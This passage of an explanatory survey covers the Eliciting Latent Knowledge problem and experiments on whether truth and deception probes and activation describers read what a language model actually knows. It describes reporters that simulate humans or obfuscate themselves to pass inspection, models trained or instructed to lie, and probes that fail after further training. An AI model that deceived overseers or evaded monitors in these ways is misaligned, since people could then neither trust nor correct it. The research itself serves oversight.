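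Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the model's answers, and the gap between them and the shared features is smaller than the first figures suggest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also finds little overlap between the features behind a probe's score and those that drive the output, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

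The calendar circles show how hard it can be to define "used". Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which month is four months from January, and Llama answered 143 of 144 correctly. Replacing a day's or month's position on the circle in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. A natural explanation is that the models add months by moving around the circle.

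*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied part of the activations from calendar questions into ordinary sums at layer 18. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the number they predicted, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and it never answered with a month. Calendar questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle of months became reliably readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

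Linear probes still helped find the real mechanism. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read where the total falls in repeating cycles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The probes' directions could also steer the model's answers to calendar questions, although the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons.

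The model probably uses the circle for the input month, since it needs the information that the question concerns August from somewhere, and the interventions of Engels and colleagues affected the answer. The circle supplies an input to the addition, but the addition happens elsewhere. Lee and colleagues recommend separating claims that a representation has formed from claims that the network uses it. The calendar case suggests that a claim about use should also state which step of the computation uses the representation.

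One common test of whether a model uses a concept, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes to Yanai Elazar and others, is to find the concept's direction with a linear probe, remove it from the activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. This test can mislead if the direction also carries a correlated concept, as happened with food in Klein's service probes. Copying in a new value can also mislead, because even linear maps can create parasite features. The calendar result is more convincing because directions learned from one task worked on another and led to particular neurons. A linear probe for "the diamond is in the vault" would need comparable support, such as predicting when the system locks the doors in situations the probe wasn't trained on.

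## The direct translator and the human simulator

The diamond in the vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that protect the diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for a person to run, so an AI system runs it.

The system relies on a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video can look good even if the diamond is gone. For example, a thief might block the camera's view with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so its internal state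 should reflect the tampering even though the video doesn't show it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a readout that takes the predictor's state and can answer many questions, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases they fully understand and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they don't.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To work out what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. Given the values of some variables, one can infer how probable the values of the others are. In this example, people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The human net has one variable for the diamond's location, with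 values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space.

Suppose a robber puts up the screen and takes the diamond. The direct translator answers as follows:

1. The predictor infers what is at each point and predicts the video.
2. The reporter searches the points for the diamond and finds it in the robber's bag.
3. It sets the human variable for location to "in a robber's bag".
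4. It answers that the diamond is not in the room.

The human simulator starts from the same state but uses less of it:

1. The predictor infers what is at each point and predicts the video.
2. The reporter takes only the actions and the video, which shows the diamond in place.
3. It works out what a person would infer from them, using the human net.
4. It answers that the diamond is in the room.

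In the training cases, people can tell from the video and the actions where the diamond is. The human simulator gives the answer they would give and the direct translator gives the true one, so both reporters match every label. If people do mislabel a case, only the human simulator reproduces the mistake, so labelling errors favour it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these errors aside, because training could produce the wrong reporter even without them.

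One response is to collect labels for cases that would fool an onlooker. A person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws gets it right. That second reporter will still fail if the AI system exploits a flaw that depends on physics nobody knows.

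AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that people could learn everything the predictor has learned with a similar amount of computation. People could also search for the changes to their own net that would most improve its predictions. But the best net might have no variable for diamonds, and people would then need a translation again before they could label anything.

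*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general result of this kind. It calls a system robustly capable if the system does as well as possible on its training objective under every change to its environment. A training strategy with no preference among robustly capable systems may produce one that simulates the process that evaluates its answers, even if every evaluation in training was correct. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The developers have the same readings but no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check answers about sunshine against the truth. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on how a system behaves, so strategies that also consider how the system produces its answers remain possible.

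### Where the comparison with grue breaks down

Both reporters are functions of the predictor's state. The human simulator takes the video and actions contained in that state and computes what a person would infer from them. If a concept only has to be definable from the state, then "the diamond is in the room" and "a person who saw this video would think the diamond is in the room" both qualify. The labels fit both, just as observations of emeralds before time t fit both "green" and "grue".

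The human simulator is not grue-like, though. Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that answer correctly except in one particular year, when they say "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, which makes training favour simpler functions, to prevent those reporters, but it may not prevent the human simulator.

The panel of twenty switches shows why. Suppose people cannot see the switches, only a display that normally shows how many are on. The system stores the switch positions s and the display's reading d. If the display worked in every labelled case, both of these readouts fit the labels:

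| Readout | Program | Bits | Answer if the display sticks at 12 with 9 switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | `lambda s,d:sum(s)>10` | 160 | No |
| Human simulator | `lambda s,d:d>10` | 120 | Yes |

The human simulator is shorter than the direct translator and takes less computation, and both are linear readouts. The requirements that exclude grue-like readouts therefore either favour the human simulator or do not distinguish between the two. People also find "the display shows at least 11" a natural concept.

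Interventions can separate the two if the switches have an effect that the display lacks, such as drawing current. But the vault's predictor outputs only a video, so the difference between "the diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there" affects its output only if the tampering later becomes visible, which may never happen.

The panel makes the human simulator unusually easy to compute, since reading a number off a display takes hardly any inference. Simulating someone who watches a video and thinks about it should be harder, which gives some hope that a penalty on the reporter could make training favor the direct translator.

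### Penalties and their counterexamples

The idea is to train the reporter to minimise

error on the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's weight. Both reporters have zero error, so training should favour the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues test each penalty as a game between a builder, who proposes it, and a breaker, who tries to describe a predictor for which the human simulator would still win.

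*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first compares the two by complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a way to draw inferences from it, while a direct translator needs only a function for each concept. The direct translator is therefore simpler if the predictor's model resembles the human one. But it may get more complex as the predictor's variables change from rigid objects to molecules, atoms or fields. The human simulator stays equally complex, because the predicted video has the same format whatever the predictor is like. If the predictor's model is large and unfamiliar enough, the human simulator is simpler, even if people only ask about diamonds.

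A more precise example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They think in terms of objects, such as an object of size 5 that moves diagonally.

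The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and "it moves diagonally" is no longer for an object of 5,000 cells than for one of 5. This assumes that a large pattern has no description much shorter than a list of its cells. One world where that is true is enough for a counterexample, but many large patterns do have a short description, so the problem may be less common than the example suggests.

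A penalty on computation time seems more promising. The predictor has already inferred where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to do a second inference in the human net. Christiano and colleagues reply that looking things up also takes time. If the predictor's net has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, a small operation on many of them could take longer than a complete human inference. The training cases may not require perfect inference in the human net, which is infeasible in general because the world contains things like encrypted messages, and an encrypted message would defeat both reporters. They leave open the possibility that someone could choose training cases hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

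Another penalty would count the reporter's own computation plus all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video depends on more of the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen, and the screen tears long afterwards. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has inferred the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed the tear, because the tear changes what people will believe.

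Sometimes, however, the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what will happen. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody could ever detect a theft, and will steal the diamond only if this works. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can determine that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter can finish sooner than the direct translator, which lowers its penalty, but its answer is wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

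Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the variables. The human simulator would still work, because it needs only the video and the actions. This penalty nearly addresses the attribution question, since a reporter that works equally well with any predictor uses little information from the one it reads.

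But a human simulator could include a few spot checks of the predictor and give nonsense answers if the results are unexpected. It would then work with only one predictor, but it would have to store information about what that predictor looks like. That might take a lot of space for a network with billions of unrelated weights, but little for a predictor that applies the same short laws of physics to every atom.

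The last penalty compares answers across cases. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the system stops him, and some of the system's action sequences repeatedly access one location in its memory. People see nothing wrong with this and would put the chances of tampering and of stopping the robber at 1% each. The predictor's model includes the fact that these accesses can corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of these cases.

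When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations. Over all cases, it therefore gives each a probability of about 25%, but almost no probability to both together. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering and 1% for a successful defence, and treats them as independent. People who compared many answers could notice the human simulator's odd correlation and penalise it, even if they didn't know what the memory accesses do.

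A more elaborate human simulator could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also think it might take less computation than translating from a very large predictor. They call this argument far from watertight, and it does seem weaker than the others, since nobody has shown that the adjustments would take little computation.

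### Random seeds, hidden codes and sudden changes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and 32 prizes, and groups most entries by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One group of entries suggests rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video and actions are the same, whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera. But a human simulator can get this reward by using the state as a random seed, a starting value from which a program generates random-looking numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 30% chance of a hidden screen. The reporter turns the state into a number between 0 and 1 and reports a screen if the number is below 0.3. Its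 answers now change with the state, but the changes give no information about whether there is a screen.

Showing that a readout's answers depend on the model's state therefore doesn't show that the model supplies the concept. Requiring simplicity doesn't exclude this reporter either, because a short program can turn any state into a random-looking number, even though people would recognise no pattern in the answers.

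Other entries reward reporters whose answers help a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Answers based on a random seed might be useless to a system with limited computing power. But a reporter can also encode information about the activations in its answers to questions the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Consistency checks make this harder, but they cannot settle every detail that people are unsure of.

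The Alignment Research Center argues that a human simulator could escape detection even if developers inspected the reporter for a model of human reasoning. Developers might, for example, measure how much they have to change the reporter to turn it into a good predictor of human behaviour. An obfuscated human simulator, rewritten so that it gives the same answers but nobody can adapt it for another purpose, would pass this test. Obfuscation makes the simulator longer and slower, but it could still be shorter and faster than a direct translator for a very complex predictor.

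Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about 2 milliseconds and happens between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives similar answers about them, while the human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its model as sentences, adding the word "not" can change the diamond from safe to stolen. The direct translator's answers would then change a lot too, so it would also be penalised.

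Developers could also train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough that the direct translator is the simplest reporter, and each later reporter would only have to differ slightly from the one before. This fails if the predictor starts to use a second way of modelling the world alongside the first. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks moving objects might begin to track individual cells as well. A direct translator would need a whole new part for the cells, and adding a human simulator instead could be simpler. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's state and simulate people for the rest. People might find this mixed reporter harder to detect than a pure human simulator.

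### Consistent for the right reasons

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. Both reporters give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers may fit because of the predictor, which could have one unit for the diamond's presence at each time and a strong connection between the two units. The human simulator's answers fit mainly because it searches for a story that agrees with human expectations.

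Training would then look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and would favour reasons that are simple or based on the predictor's structure. This is another version of the attribution question, and it seems to be the right question to ask. But Christiano and colleagues admitted they could not say what a reason is or exactly how training should use one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes two explanations of a predictor's regularities. The first is that developers selected the predictor during training to match what the camera shows, and the camera's observations have these regularities. The second uses only the predictor's weights and inputs to explain how this particular computation produces these predictions. The second explanation might let people detect when a good-looking video is produced abnormally, such as through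 a screen, without first translating the predictor's variables.

That idea has not led to a solution. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of its current work, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

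For example, suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup> have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. The alternative method starts from a general argument that the share should be about half and uses each checked number only as evidence about itself, which gives an estimate of about 50.000002%. If the general argument is wrong, fixing the estimate requires a better argument, not just more samples. This caution suits the choice between reporters because both answer correctly in cases people understand.

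Obfuscation is a problem for this programme too, since a network's finished weights might hide how it works from any feasible analysis. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by monitoring training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. It does not yet have a non-trivial example of this step that it fully understands.

### Honest translation under the wrong interpretation

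Cristian Trout argues that even a guarantee of honest translation would not be enough. Suppose a reporter maps each human word to something in the predictor's network and always gives answers that are true under this mapping. The only feedback comes from the people who supply the labels, so training favours any mapping that makes their labels true. The reporter could map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, much as "cat" refers to cherries in Putnam's permutation argument.

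Trout accepts that more labels and a preference for simple mappings would remove most accidental matches of this kind. He worries more about reporters he calls "Gödelizers", which work out what people would say and then construct a mapping that makes those statements true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians have methods for building one.

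Suppose the panel's display sticks at 12 when only 9 switches are on. A Gödelizer answers that at least 11 are on, and makes this true by letting "on" refer to some set of 12 switches. The set changes when the number on the display changes.

Such a reporter probably won't arise in training, because it does everything a human simulator does and then constructs an interpretation. Any penalty on length or time would favour the human simulator. Trout suspects that a reporter could learn to construct interpretations without simulating people first, but gives no example. The argument still shows that "true under some interpretation" is too weak a definition of honesty. The reporter must at least use the same mapping in every case, and people still have to determine which mapping is intended.

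Trout also separates what the predictor represents from what is true. If the predictor wrongly infers that the diamond is safe, a faithful translator should report that it is safe, but a correct readout of the concept would return "stolen". Trout thinks developers should aim for the faithful translator first, because checking the predictor's beliefs against the world would amount to automating science. This seems right for detecting deception, but it means that definability alone is not quite the condition a direct translator has to meet.

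Trout's remedy is to train the reporter on the answers of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Training would begin with questions about small parts of the predictor, then larger ones. The reporter would also follow the predictor through its training and record when each new concept appears. Trout compares this with the history of names. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Similarly, if developers know that the predictor is about to learn to recognise cats, they can watch for the part of the network that starts to respond to cats.

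A reporter trained this way could not succeed by looking only at the predicted video, because the experts' answers depend on the predictor's internal workings. This is an advantage over the original labels. But, as Trout acknowledges, the reporter could still learn to predict what the experts would conclude, including their systematic mistakes. He also accepts that interpretability must advance a great deal before experts could supply the answers.

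### What makes a translation correct

All these proposals assume that a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise way to specify the functions a direct translator should use, or even to explain why we should expect such functions to exist. They imagine that translation combines two links, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to the human variables. We could know that a human variable can be defined from the predictor's variables and still not know what makes a function a translation.

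Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* treats this as a problem of semantics, that is, of how a system's internal states come to be about anything. One of his answers, which resembles causal abstraction, is that a computer model represents a hurricane if changing the air pressure at one point in the model has the same kinds of effects as changing it in the real storm. Training could therefore penalise a reporter when changes to the predictor's state do not have the effects that the reporter's translation implies.

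This simple match fails when the predictor makes inferences. If the predictor infers that it rained because the street is wet, changing its record of the street can change its conclusion about the rain, although wet streets don't cause rain. Demski's next proposal lets the reporter decide how to represent an intervention. To consider what would follow if the diamond were gone, the reporter modifies the predictor's state, the predictor recomputes whatever depends on the change, and the reporter answers further questions from the result. The reporter has to answer each question separately, without being told what the intervention was.

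The human simulator can cheat here too. It writes "suppose the diamond is gone" in some part of the predictor's state, reads the note back when the next question comes, and simulates a person thinking about that possibility. The Alignment Research Center gave a prize to a version of the proposal and presented the same counterexample. The trick resembles the alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, which can store an algorithm's results in activations that never occur in normal use. Demski notes that the cheating reporter would look suspicious, because it reads its instructions from the same place for every question. This might be a basis for a better test.

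He also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. For a reporter, Demski replaces the last two conditions with a high correlation between the answer and the fact. This leads him to an idealised reporter that answers a question X with

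P<sub>H</sub>(X | everything the predictor computed),

where P<sub>H</sub> gives the probabilities that a person would reach after unlimited thought. In the same notation, the human simulator answers with

P<sub>H</sub>(X | the video and the actions).

Demski admits that his reporter is slightly absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can work out. He argues that if another method were better and people could find out why, they would already use it in their ideal reasoning, and that if they could never find out why, they would have no good reason to trust it.

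On this view, the human simulator's fault is that it gives its human model too little evidence, not that it uses a human model at all. This describes the goal helpfully, but it assumes people could understand the predictor given enough time. It also ignores limits on computation, since no reporter could carry out unlimited thought.

### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that these counterexamples may never arise in practice. No real network is a Bayes net with 10<sup>13</sup> variables or a simulation of every atom in a room, and a trained network probably mixes rules of thumb, correlations and several kinds of model.

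Christiano and colleagues agree that their example is simplified. They reply that a network could plausibly reason this way about some things, and that it would be strange if a good method failed just because the predictor used a Bayes net. They also doubt that messiness makes honest reporting easier, although it might delay the problem. For example, a method that fails for Bayes nets with more than 10<sup>9</sup> parameters might keep working for messy networks until they reach 10<sup>12</sup>. They want a method that works whatever training produces, because one that depends on people being able to check the answers may fail, with little warning, soon after AI systems surpass human abilities. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that such a method exists.

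This is a good reason to look for a worst-case method, but the counterexamples show only that the human simulator would receive a lower penalty for some possible predictors, not how likely each penalty is to fail. Where a network stores a concept as a single direction in its activations, the direct translator is a weighted sum and should be much simpler than a reporter that has to model human reasoning from scratch.

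However, Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor probably already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse instead of starting from scratch. What people would believe might then be as easy to read from the predictor's state as what is true, just as it is on the panel with a display. This possibility seems especially relevant to language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

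Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and different data if they were given a powerful system and had little time to prepare. They would treat an action as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. Disagreement would usually mean that some reporters were simulating people, so the alarming answer would deserve more weight even if only one reporter gave it. This works only if at least one reporter detects the problem, and it would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

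## Which function a trained readout learns: experiments on language models

The reporters in the vault example are hypothetical, but researchers can run small versions of the experiment on real language models. They train a readout on cases where the intended concept and a rival concept agree, then test it on cases where the two disagree and the researchers know the right answer.

Many of these experiments score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

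### Early experiments

In 2022, Collin Burns and others tried to find a direction for truth without using labels. They wrote each yes/no question as two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded a language model's activations on both. Suppose a probe gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. If the probe tracks truth, these should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a linear probe to minimise the average of

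(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that many features besides truth pass this test. Any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question mentions an animal, gives a probe with zero error. The probe sets p₁ to the rule's value and p₂ to the opposite, so the two add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The proof allows the probe to be any function, so they also ran experiments to see what training finds in practice. When the text included a character's opinion, the method could pick out that opinion instead of the correct answer. They conclude that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

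Alex Mallen and others (2023) trained linear probes with labels only from cases where the model was truthful. They had fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The probes were meant to learn the correct answer but could instead have learned the answer the model gave, since the two agreed in the training prompts, which never mentioned Bob. On prompts that did mention Bob, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

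These probes therefore mostly learned the truth, and much of their success carried over from easy questions to hard ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that generalise to questions whose answers people can't verify. The hard questions were only a substitute for such questions, since the researchers knew the answers.

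In 2023, Fabien Roger and others built a benchmark closer to the vault example. A language model predicts several measurements of whether an event happened. The intended concept is whether the event really happened, and the rival is whether all the measurements are positive. A detector has to separate real events from cases where someone tampered with the measurements. Their techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but fell short of the best possible performance.

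### The truth or the expected answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found a case where probes learned the rival almost perfectly. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its instructions. It should reveal the bit if the user claims to be an ally and give the opposite value if the user claims to be an opponent. Each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the letters change every time, so a probe can't succeed by learning one letter.

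The intended concept is the secret bit, and the rival is the answer the task prescribes. The two are identical on every ally prompt, so training a truth probe on ally prompts is the same as training a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared such probes with others trained on both ally and opponent prompts, with the true bit as the label in every case. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on new opponent prompts, using each model's final layer.

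| Model | False answers to opponents | Probe trained on ally prompts | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with different settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

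When an opponent asks, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the bit has one of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probes trained on both kinds of prompt show that the bit was still linearly decodable, so training had not removed the truth from the model. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so it is unclear how much the extra examples contributed.

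The last two models gave opponents the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth. The training labels did not determine which function the probes learned, so something else did. A small difference in the training examples can be enough, as two probes on Llama-3.1-8B show. Their training examples differed only in the system prompt, and both probes were perfect on new ally prompts. On the same opponent prompts, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

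Which function a probe learns also depends on the layer it reads. In the models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, ally-trained probes that failed at the final layer ranked the truth perfectly at earlier layers. Mallen and others also found that probes in middle layers usually recover the knowledge represented in the model. This is likely because the last layers prepare the output, which makes the coming answer more prominent there.

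Jayabahu's most important caveat is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may be reading a copy of the input. In a second task, the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of prompt stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the model computes the inferred bit. However, no model reliably deceived opponents in this second task, so the task does not reproduce the main result.

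Choosing between the two probes by their effect on behaviour would have selected the worse guide to the truth. Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive, then added each probe's direction to the layer 32 activations at various strengths and counted truthful answers to opponents when the bit was 1. With the ally-trained direction, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93%. With the direction trained on both kinds of prompt, which tracked the truth better, it ranged only from 37% to 52%.

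### What deception probes detect

Probes for deception have the same ambiguity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive. Jayabahu reports that these probes detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. But in such training data, lying largely coincides with being instructed to lie. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit, so none was a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

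A probe can also learn writing style instead of the intended concept. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile under eight changes of style. Training on varied styles restored their AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on unseen styles, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Lennart Bürger and others fixed a similar problem in truth probes. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether the statement was affirmative or negated, and adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

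As with Klein's probes, these remedies depend on someone thinking of the rival first. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to recognise lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies had the same format in all three subjects, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the format. Testing on new subjects does little to rule out that rival, because the format doesn't change with the subject.

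Further training of the model can also make a probe perform worse. Mohammad Taufeeque and others found that the average score of deception probes in new domains fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, although the training had not rewarded the models for evading the probes. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance is not enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth, not that confusion between the truth and the expected answer explains this drop.

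Training cases where the rival functions differ may also be unavailable. Jayabahu points out that if nobody has caught a model lying, the people monitoring it may have no labelled examples of its lies.

### Models that describe activations

A probe answers only one question, but a reporter should answer many in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to train language models for this. These models, called describers here, receive activations from another model, the target, and produce text about them.

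A describer can answer correctly because the target's activations contain the answer, because it reconstructs the input text from the activations and infers the answer from that text, or because it learned the answer in its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran experiments designed to distinguish these explanations. Those experiments directly test the attribution question.

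The first experiments used factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. A describer trained to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% correct. The same language model, given only the text, also averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the model given only the text scored 68%, and the describer scored 61%.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method did as well as the describer on most kinds of question. It is a trained version of the readout that reverses the network's computation and starts again from the input, so success on these questions is weak evidence about what the target contributes.

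For a stricter test, they fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people with invented tastes, which the describer had not been given. The describers got every question wrong. In the reverse test, the describer had been given the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful describer should have failed, but the trained one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing among them could produce a score of about 10%, but it is a less likely explanation for the higher scores.

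More varied training helps. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, classification tasks and predictions of nearby words. They tested the describers on fine-tuned targets that had learned the randomly assigned tastes of 100 invented people. The prompt gave only a name, and the describer started from the original model, so neither contained the answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

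These figures are low, but the input text and the describer's own knowledge cannot easily explain them. Other targets had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The describer named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the describer's answers were often wrong, and it did not indicate which ones were uncertain.

A clean control holds the text fixed and changes only the target. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a describer gave three different answers when the same text was run through three targets with different secret words. A describer that only recovered the text would have given the same answer for all three. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations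 from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a describer, which recovered the secret word for most of the targets.

With the same kind of control, a describer did poorly on states that arise without fine-tuning. *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on Qwen3-32B with maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in responses to both versions. The intended concept was whether the target had been working on an incomplete problem. The describer gave the same answer for both versions for 53 of the phrases and never correctly identified the missing information.

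In another test, the researchers asked the describer whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China. The describer's answer was yes, with details, but it had started as a copy of Qwen and had learned the same facts. Its answers sometimes contained more of this information when the researchers gave it no activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to make training examples that a describer can't solve by recovering the text. It reports modest reductions in how often describers invent things or give vague answers.

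A describer can also read a fact and fail to report it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word. The oracles could find the word but did not report it. The target may therefore have a concept even if the describer does not report it.

### Descriptions that only have to identify an activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled answers. One language model, the describer, turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

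*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. A describer that mixed up diamonds and eggs, like the reporter in Trout's example, would still get its reward if the reconstructor had learned the same code.

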